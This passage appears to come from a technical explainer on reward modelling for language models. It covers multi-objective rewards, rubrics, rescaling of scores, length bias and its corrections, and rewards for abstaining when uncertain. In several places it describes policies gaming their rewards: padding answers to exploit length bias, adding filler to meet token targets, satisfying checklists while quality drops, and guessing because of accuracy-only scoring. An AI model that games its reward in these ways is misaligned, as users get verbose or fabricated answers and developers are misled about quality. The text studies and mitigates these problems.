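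Human judges preferred the resulting fine-grained policy to one trained on the overall preferences in 30.5% of comparisons, preferred the other policy in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties. The advantage is modest, and the policy was T5-large, a very small model by current standards. Varying the relevance weight while holding the factuality weight at 0.5 and the completeness weight at 0.3 gave a more useful result.

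| Relevance weight | Sub-sentences judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 109.6 |

The reward for a single sentence may explain why small changes in the relevance weight had such large effects. A true but irrelevant sentence with two sub-sentences earns 0.5 for factuality and loses twice the relevance weight, for a total of $-0.3$, $-0.1$ or $+0.1$ when the weight is 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2. At the lowest weight, adding such sentences increases the reward, and the policy can find plenty of them in the passages.

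Removing a reward model had even larger effects. Without the relevance model, average length rose from 101.8 to 179.3 as the policy copied from the passages. Without the factuality model, answers became shorter and more direct, but the share of sentences judged factual fell from 82.5% to 64.0%.

These scores come from the same reward models that trained the policies, so they may overstate the policies' quality. Wu and colleagues also read 30 examples, and 24 fitted the pattern in the table. The link between length and factuality probably depends on the task, though. A policy can safely add true sentences when it has passages to copy from, but if it answers from memory, a longer answer gives it more chances to make a mistake.

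### Rubrics and automatic checks

A team can give a language model a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have it score a response on each one instead of training a reward model. For the Suez question, the rubric might include giving the date as 17 November 1869, making no false claims and staying within two sentences. In the standard version, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses as a baseline, the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. Adding up the scores for each objective separately gives a reward vector. The criteria can change with every prompt, so the rubric can specify the right length for each question.

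*Autorubric* (2026) trained a model this way using 402 prompts, each with about seven yes/no criteria on average, and set aside 81 of them for validation. On those 81, the mean score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the average response shrank from 1,097 to 733 tokens. The score gain is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose which version of the model to keep. Still, the result shows that optimising a rubric score doesn't have to make answers longer.

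*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, argues that rubrics are better than single scores because they keep the feedback on each dimension. Part of its evidence against single scores is a theorem that actually shows a limitation of rubrics. The theorem states that for any fixed and finite set of criteria, there is some true reward function that the rubric misses completely. A policy trained on a checklist can therefore satisfy every item while getting worse at whatever the list leaves out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is about reducing this kind of exploitation.

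A program can check some criteria without a judge. It can compare an answer with a known solution, count tokens, or test an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u", an example from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Such checks take little compute and give the same result every time, but they only measure what the code looks for. A search for "1869" would accept "People often say 1869, but it was 1867", even though that answer rejects 1869. Similarly, a token count measures length, which is not the same as verbosity.

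### Putting the scores on a common scale

Adding two scores together assumes that a one-point difference means the same on both, and none of these training methods guarantees that. In a Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores depends on how consistently raters choose one over the other. If 95% of raters agree about which answer is more concise, the fitted gap is about 2.9. If only 60% agree about which is more truthful, the gap is about 0.4. Concision then counts about seven times as much in the sum, only because it is easier to judge.

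Existing reward models differ even more in the scale of their scores. *reward-lens* (2026), which introduces a tool for inspecting reward models, compared ArmoRM with a model from Skywork that outputs a single score. The average difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair was 4 to 10 points for Skywork, depending on the quality tested, and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. Adding the two models' scores would therefore almost always produce the same ranking as Skywork's scores alone.

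Here is an invented example in which helpfulness scores have ten times the spread of truthfulness scores, and both have a weight of 1:

| Response | Helpfulness | Truthfulness (0 to 1) | Sum of raw scores | Sum after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 7 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 0 |
| F | 4 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 1.22 |
| G | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | −1.22 |

The raw sum ranks the responses exactly as helpfulness does, and the least truthful one wins. Truthfulness couldn't have changed the order, because the helpfulness scores are 3 points apart and a truthfulness score can vary by at most 1. The last column first subtracts each objective's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

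$$z_k(x,y) = \frac{r_k(x,y) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Now F wins, since it has average helpfulness and the highest truthfulness. Equal weights on the raw scores were effectively weights of 10 to 1. A developer might want a 10 to 1 weighting, but should choose it deliberately.

The standard deviation should come from responses to the same prompt, because training compares those responses with each other. *Poolwise* reports that differences between prompts account for 57% of the variance in scores from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, an NVIDIA reward model. The standard deviation within a prompt is therefore about two-thirds of the overall standard deviation ($\sqrt{0.43} \approx 0.66$), so dividing by the overall figure would give this model too little influence.

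Rescaling can also magnify noise. If all the responses to a prompt are equally truthful, their truthfulness scores differ only because of the reward model's errors, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns those errors into large rewards. Estimating each objective's standard deviation once, on a varied set of prompts, reduces this risk.

### Reweighting HelpSteer's training data

A developer can also change the balance earlier, by changing how much each dataset counts when the reward model learns. Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Problems*, do this with HelpSteer. An outer problem chooses the dataset weights, and an inner one fits the reward model to the weighted data. The outer problem minimises

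$$\max_{k}\; \lambda_k\, \ell_k$$

where $\ell_k$ is the model's squared error on validation ratings for attribute $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is that attribute's importance. The method therefore works on whichever weighted error is currently largest.

Zhang and colleagues used all five HelpSteer attributes as validation targets, but their training data covered only two. Their three training sets contained the same responses, with coherence ratings as labels in one, verbosity ratings in another and random numbers in the third. They gave one attribute an importance of 0.96 and the others 0.01 each, then repeated this for every attribute to produce a range of trade-offs. By their measure, this range covered 1.36 to 1.67 times the area that three earlier methods reached. Complexity and verbosity behaved alike, and differently from the other three attributes.

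The method looks promising for searching through trade-offs, but the experiment provides little evidence about RLHF in practice. The reward model was a small network, and it appears to give each response a single score that has to match five different ratings. A model with five outputs would avoid some of the conflict between attributes. The team also didn't train a policy on these rewards. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter language model directly on HelpSteer responses, again choosing how much weight to give each training set. The validation set for verbosity consisted of responses rated 3 or 4, so improving on verbosity meant becoming more verbose.

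### How these models compare in recent tests

In 2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, close to the 89.3 of a 340-billion-parameter model and well above the 83.6 of the single-score model it was built on. In 2025, the 8-billion-parameter version of the jointly trained model described earlier matched ArmoRM at 90.4, using about 20,000 rated responses compared with ArmoRM's 585,000. *RewardBench 2* is much harder, and on most prompts a model must pick the one good response out of four. A single-score model from Skywork had the highest average in its 2025 results, at 84.1. ArmoRM isn't among the 21 top models listed, the lowest of which scored 72.5. On factuality alone, a language-model judge called LMUnit came first with 87.2, ahead of Skywork's 84.6.

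Rubrics have mixed results. On three general benchmarks in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a Skywork single-score model averaged 90.3, the paper's own rubric method 87.2, and a judge with no rubric 87.0. Two other rubric methods averaged only 78.5 and 68.1, so a poor rubric can be worse than none. The paper's method beat Skywork by 81.9 to 64.1 on following precise instructions, where success is easy to write down as criteria. *Open Rubric System* (2026) also reports that its rubric method holds up better than single-score models on the hardest pairs in the RM-Bench benchmark.

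A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will produce a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. When Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on *RewardBench 2* led to similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy had different starting points, even closely related ones. For example, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct was a poor match for a Tulu 3 policy, although both descend from the same base model. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a top reward model's training recipe to one's own base model rather than using the top model itself.

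Another limitation of these benchmarks is that they test only whether a model picks the better response overall. For multi-objective training, the most important test is whether the model's truthfulness and helpfulness outputs measure different things. Pairs like the Suez answers A and C would test this.

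## Stopping length from being rewarded as quality

Separate outputs for helpfulness and truthfulness achieve little if both partly measure length, as most of ArmoRM's outputs did before correction. Length bias starts as a slight tendency in the preference data, grows when a reward model learns from that data, and grows again when a policy trains on the reward.

### From a slight preference to much longer answers

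Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied the role of length at every stage of RLHF on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to open-ended questions. Stack infers preferences from upvotes on technical StackExchange answers. RLCD contains pairs of dialogue responses that a language model wrote, one of them under a prompt designed to make it worse. For each dataset, the team trained a reward model and then a policy with PPO, starting from 7-billion-parameter Llama models.

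| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Pairs in which the reward model picked the winner | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

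On WebGPT, the reward model did only about six points better than a rule that always picks the longer answer. Yet its scores had a 0.72 correlation with length, far stronger than the 55.7% in the first row would suggest. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair. For most pairs, the gap between the two scores stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. When it was confident, it usually scored the longer response higher, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter response was preferred. Length is probably easier to learn because it is visible in every pair, whereas judging an explanation takes knowledge of the subject.

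A policy can then raise its reward on almost any prompt by writing more. To measure how much of the gain came from this, the team grouped responses by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among responses of similar length. Less of the gain came from length on Stack, partly because its starting answers were already close to the length limit.

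Other experiments show the same amplification. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used dialogue data in which preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. A model trained on those pairs with DPO wrote answers about twice as long on average. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) removed the KL penalty while training a model to summarise Reddit posts. The summaries became more than four times as long, and their win rate with GPT-4 as judge was 42%, compared with 58% with the penalty.

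Shen and colleagues also measured the correlation between reward and length on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. It was 0.39 for the reward model built on BLOOMZ, 0.28 for the one built on LLaMA and 0.18 for the one built on Alpaca. These correlations appear to be calculated across responses to different prompts, so they aren't directly comparable with the much stronger ones in the table.

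### Rewarding nothing but length

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content entirely:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $L$ is the target length, fixed for each dataset at between 120 and 250 tokens. The reward is highest when the response has exactly $L$ tokens. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared each trained policy with the model it started from.

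| Win rate over the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight samples, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length formula did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences. The simulated annotators' preference for long answers may explain part of this result, but not all of it. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy reached the target length by writing more descriptive answers.

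The result is a good reason to distrust a rising win rate as evidence that a model has learned what people value. It is weaker evidence of how much of the progress in today's models is due to length, because these were small models whose answers were short to begin with. Making short answers longer can really improve them, but a model that already writes several paragraphs has less to gain.

### Charging for length

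The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for each token, and it acts during reinforcement learning without changing the reward model. Singhal and colleagues used a version that scales with the reward:

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) + \left(1 - \frac{|y|}{N}\right)\sigma$$

They set $N$ close to the average length before training, and $\sigma$ is a running estimate of the reward's standard deviation. A response of $N$ tokens keeps its score, and one of $2N$ tokens loses one standard deviation. On RLCD, this cut the average length after PPO from 94 to 72 tokens, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward did not rise during training. That makes sense for WebGPT, because nearly all of the available gain came from length, which the penalty cancelled.

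Choosing the size of the penalty by hand is guesswork. A team can instead estimate it by scoring many responses, fitting a line that predicts the score from the length, and subtracting the part that length predicts. Suppose the line has a slope of 0.002 per token, and two responses to the same prompt score 2.0 at 100 tokens and 2.6 at 400 tokens:

$$2.0 - 0.002 \times 100 = 1.8, \qquad 2.6 - 0.002 \times 400 = 1.8$$

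The line predicts a gap of 0.6 for 300 extra tokens, so length accounts for the entire difference in score. The corrected scores are equal, and the reward does not push the policy toward either response.

This correction works on any finished reward model. A version by Huang and colleagues fits the line separately for each response, using other responses of similar length. According to DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), this version raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points.

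### Training the reward model to ignore length

Another option is to keep the bias out of the reward model. Singhal and colleagues removed training pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at every difference in length. On WebGPT, this eliminated the reward model's correlation with length but reduced its accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The best result came on Stack, where accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the policy trained on the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and won 57% of comparisons with the standard policy.

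Adding data did less harm than removing it. The team created pairs in which a response to the prompt is preferred over a response to a different prompt. A reward model can rank these pairs reliably only by checking whether the response fits the prompt. Correlations with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The effect on the trained policies was mixed, with win rates over standard PPO of 58% on Stack, 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD.

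Shen and colleagues trained two reward models together, using their combined output to predict the human choice. The main model had 7 billion parameters. The second had only 560 million, a higher learning rate and random noise in its input, all of which made it more likely to learn crude cues such as length. Once the small model accounts for length, having the main model learn it too does little to improve the combined prediction. The team then used only the main model for PPO.

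This was a partial fix. The correlations fell from 0.39, 0.28 and 0.18 to 0.30, 0.22 and 0.15. With the Alpaca model, PPO lengthened answers by about 14% instead of 34%, and human judges preferred the corrected policy to the standard one by about 57 to 43, counting ties as half.

ODIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses one network with two outputs, one for length and one for quality. Reinforcement learning can then use the quality score alone. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, object that ODIN and simple penalties assume a straight-line relationship between length and reward. Their method learns the shape of the relationship. They first train an ordinary reward model, bias included. A small network that receives only the response's length then learns to predict the reward, which gives a curve $\hat r(|y|)$.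 Finally, they continue training the reward model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \big|\rho\big(r(x,y),\, \hat r(|y|)\big)\big|$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the reward and the curve's prediction. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so that the curve still fits the reward model as it changes.

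The curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened or, in some cases, fell slightly. If the length effect in the worked example stopped growing at 100 tokens, both responses would lose 0.2, leaving scores of 1.8 and 2.4. The straight-line correction would have wrongly removed the longer response's entire lead.

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods using reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. They also used each reward model to pick the preferred response in 8,000 pairs, trained a policy on those choices with DPO, and used GPT-4 to compare that policy with the starting model.

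| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy when the longer response won | Accuracy when the shorter response won | Policy's average tokens | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 61.7% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 62.9% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 63.2% |
| Bias Fitting | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 67.3% |

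Bias Fitting lost seven points of accuracy on pairs that the longer response won and gained nearly nine on the others. Overall accuracy fell slightly because the longer response won 58% of the test pairs, so relying on length improves accuracy on this test. A small drop on such a test is therefore no reason to reject a correction. With Gemma2-9B, overall accuracy rose from 66.4% to 67.3%. But some of the longer responses that won surely deserved to, and these figures don't show how many of those pairs the corrected model now gets wrong.

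### A length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Park and colleagues put the penalty into the objective before deriving the loss. The policy then maximises $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$ minus the usual KL term. The exact solution $\pi^*$ has the same form as in the first section, with $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$ in place of $r(x,y)$, and solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \alpha|y| + \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

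The last step is to substitute this into the Bradley–Terry loss. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)\right]$$

Without the last term, this is the ordinary DPO loss. With it, length accounts for part of a longer response's win, so the policy learns less from that pair. Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$, one of the values that Park and colleagues used for dialogue, and the two responses differ by 100 tokens. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 in the update. With the length term, the weight is 0.27 if the winner is longer and 0.73 if it is shorter, so wins by shorter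 responses count nearly three times as much.

Park and colleagues tested the loss on dialogue and summarisation using a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 as the judge. Average length stayed much closer to the starting model's. At the same $\beta$, win rates rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant.

The advantage of length regularisation was clearer at equal lengths. A large $\beta$ keeps answers short, but it also limits every other change to the policy. Length-regularised policies with a smaller $\beta$ had higher win rates than ordinary DPO at $\beta = 0.5$ for the same average answer length, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. Singhal and colleagues found a similar drawback with PPO. Tripling the KL penalty cut WebGPT answers from 230 to 120 tokens, but the policy won only 45% of comparisons with the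 standard one.

### Newer reward models can over-correct

Most of these experiments used reward models trained for the purpose. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five published reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2. For grade-school maths problems, they collected an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171) and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer (477). They then counted how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, which should not depend on length.

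| Reward model | Concise correct answer, before | Concise, after correction | Verbose correct answer, before | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

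The older DeBERTa model has the usual bias toward length. It picked verbose correct answers 83.7% of the time, but only because they were long. With concise answers, or after the correction, it did no better than guessing. The four newer models err in the opposite direction, choosing wrong answers more often when the right one is wordy. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that the models' developers curated to remove the preference for length. The rewrites came from an 8-billion-parameter model, so some may also contain new mistakes or muddled explanations that a reward model should mark down.

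Their correction works inside the reward model. They average its internal activations over verbose answers, subtract the average over concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents verbosity. They then remove that direction from each response's activation $\mathbf{h}$ before the last layer computes the score:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

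This removes the information about verbosity itself, so it can reduce a preference for either long or short answers. A per-token penalty would have made the four newer models worse. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models lost no accuracy, while AllenAI's fell from 79.8% to 77.9%.

Fein and colleagues also compared removing the verbosity direction with Huang and colleagues' length subtraction. Each reward model had to pick the best of 64 responses to a prompt. Subtraction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together, but among responses to the same prompt the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. The share of correct picks on maths problems fell from 62.1% to 61.2%. Removing the verbosity direction lowered the same-prompt correlation to 0.04 and raised the share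 of correct maths picks to 62.8%.

The subtraction can fail in this way because a line fitted across prompts mixes the reward model's length bias with differences between the prompts. Some prompts need longer answers and also tend to receive higher scores, which can happen even if the reward model doesn't give the longer of two answers to the same question a higher score. Teams should therefore measure length bias within each prompt as well.

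On open-ended prompts, though, the new method made the AllenAI model's picks worse. Their win rate against the uncorrected model's picks was 46%, even after an adjustment for length. Fein and colleagues also had to build a new verbosity direction for those prompts instead of reusing the one from maths.

### When an answer should be long

One objection to all these corrections is that longer answers are sometimes better because of what they contain. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often value detail, that some users ask for it, and that the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero. In the rubric study from the first section, longer answers scored higher because they covered more of what the question required. Training can also make answers both longer and more accurate. In an example from Singhal and colleagues, a model was asked which of four mixtures a magnet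 would separate. Before PPO, it gave a short, incorrect answer, choosing paper and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails and added a paragraph about the other options.

Suppose that half of the fitted slope of 0.002 per token in the subtraction example reflects useful content. The right correction would then be 0.001 per token, leaving scores of 1.9 and 2.2. Subtracting the full 0.002 would erase a real advantage. A team could compare pairs of responses edited to differ only in padding to help estimate how much of the slope reflects useful content.

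A general penalty doesn't force every answer to be short. If an extra paragraph adds more to the quality score than it costs, the policy still gains by writing it. But this relies on the quality score rising more for detail when the user wants detail, and a biased reward model may reward detail equally everywhere. A target that depends on the prompt, like the earlier one for verbosity ratings, supplies the missing information:

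$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,\big|\,|y| - L(x)\,\big|$$

Here $L(x)$ is the right length for prompt $x$. Suppose Suez answer B has 30 tokens and answer C has 300, and a poor reward model gives each answer a score that doesn't depend on whether the user wants only the date or background for an essay. The table uses $\alpha = 0.002$.

| Answer | Quality score | General penalty | Target of 30 tokens (date only) | Target of 300 tokens (essay) |
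|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: one sentence | 2.2 | 2.14 | 2.20 | 1.66 |
| C: a few paragraphs | 2.6 | 2.00 | 2.06 | 2.60 |

B wins for both users under the general penalty, but C wins for the essay under the targets. A target also discourages answers that are too short, which a penalty never does.

With separate objectives, a team can first remove the length bias from the helpfulness and truthfulness scores, then express the desired length through the verbosity objective. If the bias stays in the helpfulness score, it will work against whatever verbosity target the team chooses.

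Finding $L(x)$ is the hard part. Some prompts specify it, as in "answer in two sentences". For other prompts, a team could predict it from verbosity ratings or the lengths of good answers to similar prompts. ALBM, a 2025 method by Bu and colleagues, uses a component that analyses the prompt and adjusts the reward accordingly. Because these predictions can be wrong, a range of acceptable lengths is safer than a single number. A token target can also encourage padding, because a policy with 200 tokens of useful material and a target of 300 can get a higher reward by adding filler. A verbosity rating that distinguishes filler from detail avoids this, but requires a judge or a trained model.

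## Rewarding truthful answers without losing useful ones

A truthfulness score with no length bias can still produce a poor assistant, because a model can avoid errors by being less helpful. It makes no errors if it answers "I don't know" to every question. It also makes fewer errors if it leaves out detail, because each claim it adds can be wrong. If every claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a one-claim answer is free of errors 95% of the time and a ten-claim answer only about 60% of the time.

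### When to say "I don't know"

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. If the model's best guess has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score from answering is $p - \lambda(1-p)$. Answering pays when this is above zero, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The model should answer when it is more than 50% sure if $\lambda = 1$, 75% if $\lambda = 3$, and 90% if $\lambda = 9$. With $\lambda = 0$, even a wild guess beats abstaining. HelpSteer's correctness ratings create the same incentive to guess, because a response that doesn't attempt the task scores as badly as a false one.

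Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that accuracy-only scoring is a major reason models still hallucinate. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores, so a method that makes a model abstain when uncertain can seem to make it worse. Adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't change that while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

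Their remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, since the penalty determines how confident the model should be before answering. (The paper pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they were still too confident. At penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

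The same experiment tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated penalty, the safeguard reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty, it improved every model's score at every penalty tested. This result supports the claim about incentives, but it doesn't show how much of the problem in released models comes from developers pursuing accuracy.

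No single $\lambda$ suits every question, because a made-up weight limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that answer from a collection of documents, uses a penalty of 4 and therefore a threshold of 80%.

### TruthRL: the same rule as a training reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO with a reward of $+1$ for a correct answer, $0$ for abstaining and $-1$ for a wrong answer. If a share $c$ of the responses to a question is correct and a share $e$ is wrong, the group's average reward is $c - e$, so an abstention scores $e - c$ above the average. Training therefore encourages abstention on questions that the policy gets wrong more often than right. This is the 50% threshold again, but applied to the share of the policy's answers that are correct, so the policy never has to state a confidence.

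The table shows how far each response's reward is above or below its group's average in two invented groups of eight. GRPO then divides these differences by the group's standard deviation. The binary reward gives $-1$ to any response that isn't correct, including an abstention.

| Group | Reward | Correct | Abstains | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 2 abstain, 5 wrong | binary | +1.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
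| 1 correct, 2 abstain, 5 wrong | three-level | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 correct, 2 abstain, 1 wrong | binary | +0.75 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 5 correct, 2 abstain, 1 wrong | three-level | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

With the binary reward, abstaining never scores higher than making something up, whereas the three-level reward pushes the policy to abstain on the first question and answer the second. But if all eight responses abstain, every reward equals the average, so the policy learns nothing from that question, even if it could have worked out the answer.

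Wei and colleagues trained two small models on questions from the CRAG benchmark, with and without retrieved documents. These are the results on CRAG for Llama 3.1 8B with documents. R-Tuning, a rival method, samples 256 answers to each training question, relabels the question with "I don't know" if none is correct, and fine-tunes the model on the labels.

| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
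|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Imitating the reference answers | 50.7% | 0% | 49.3% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 18.5% | 33.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| TruthRL, three-level reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

TruthRL's accuracy was 3.7 points lower than the binary reward's, but its error rate was 20.1 points lower. It is the better policy if an error is more than about 0.18 times as bad as a correct answer is good. On the hardest questions, which almost no method answered correctly, TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time, while the most accurate of the other methods were wrong almost every time.

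But accuracy didn't rise everywhere. For Qwen2.5 7B without documents, averaged over four benchmarks, training cut wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%, but it also cut correct ones from 22.7% to 18.6%. The trained model abstained on more than two-thirds of the questions. With documents, it answered 37.6% correctly and got 14.6% wrong, so providing documents improved usefulness far more than any change to the penalty could.

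Abstention learned through R-Tuning can generalise badly. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems unlike the training questions, the R-Tuning model abstained 91.3% of the time. The TruthRL model abstained 2.7% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns $a$, and correct and wrong answers still earn $+1$ and $-1$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when $p > (1+a)/2$. The last two columns of this table give the share of correct answers minus $\lambda$ times the share of wrong ones, in percentage points.

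| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward is best, but they score the policies with $\lambda = 1$, the penalty for which a neutral reward is the right choice. If a developer thinks an error is three times as bad as a correct answer is good, the policy that abstains most scores highest.

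A developer can also postpone the choice of threshold by training the model to state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between $q$ and that result. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

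$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

This is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its confidence honestly. Someone who needs the date for a textbook can then require higher confidence than someone settling an argument.

### Details that the model doesn't know

Most answers contain several claims, and the abstention rule applies to each. An omitted claim scores 0, a true one scores 1 and a false one scores $-\lambda$. Suppose a model writing about the Suez Canal could make four claims, with confidences of 99%, 95%, 85% and 60%.

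| Claims included | Expected share that are true | Expected total, λ = 1 | Expected total, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 99% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| First two | 97% | 1.88 | 1.76 |
| First three | 93% | 2.58 | 2.16 |
| All four | 85% | 2.78 | 1.56 |

A reward based on the share of true claims is highest when the model says as little as possible. The totals are highest when the answer includes every claim above the threshold, which is all four claims at $\lambda = 1$ and three at $\lambda = 3$.

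A model can become less truthful even before reinforcement learning, when it learns to imitate good answers. An expert's answer may contain facts the model never learned, and imitating it teaches the model to produce similar detail whether or not it knows the facts. In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing claims unfamiliar to the model from the training answers.

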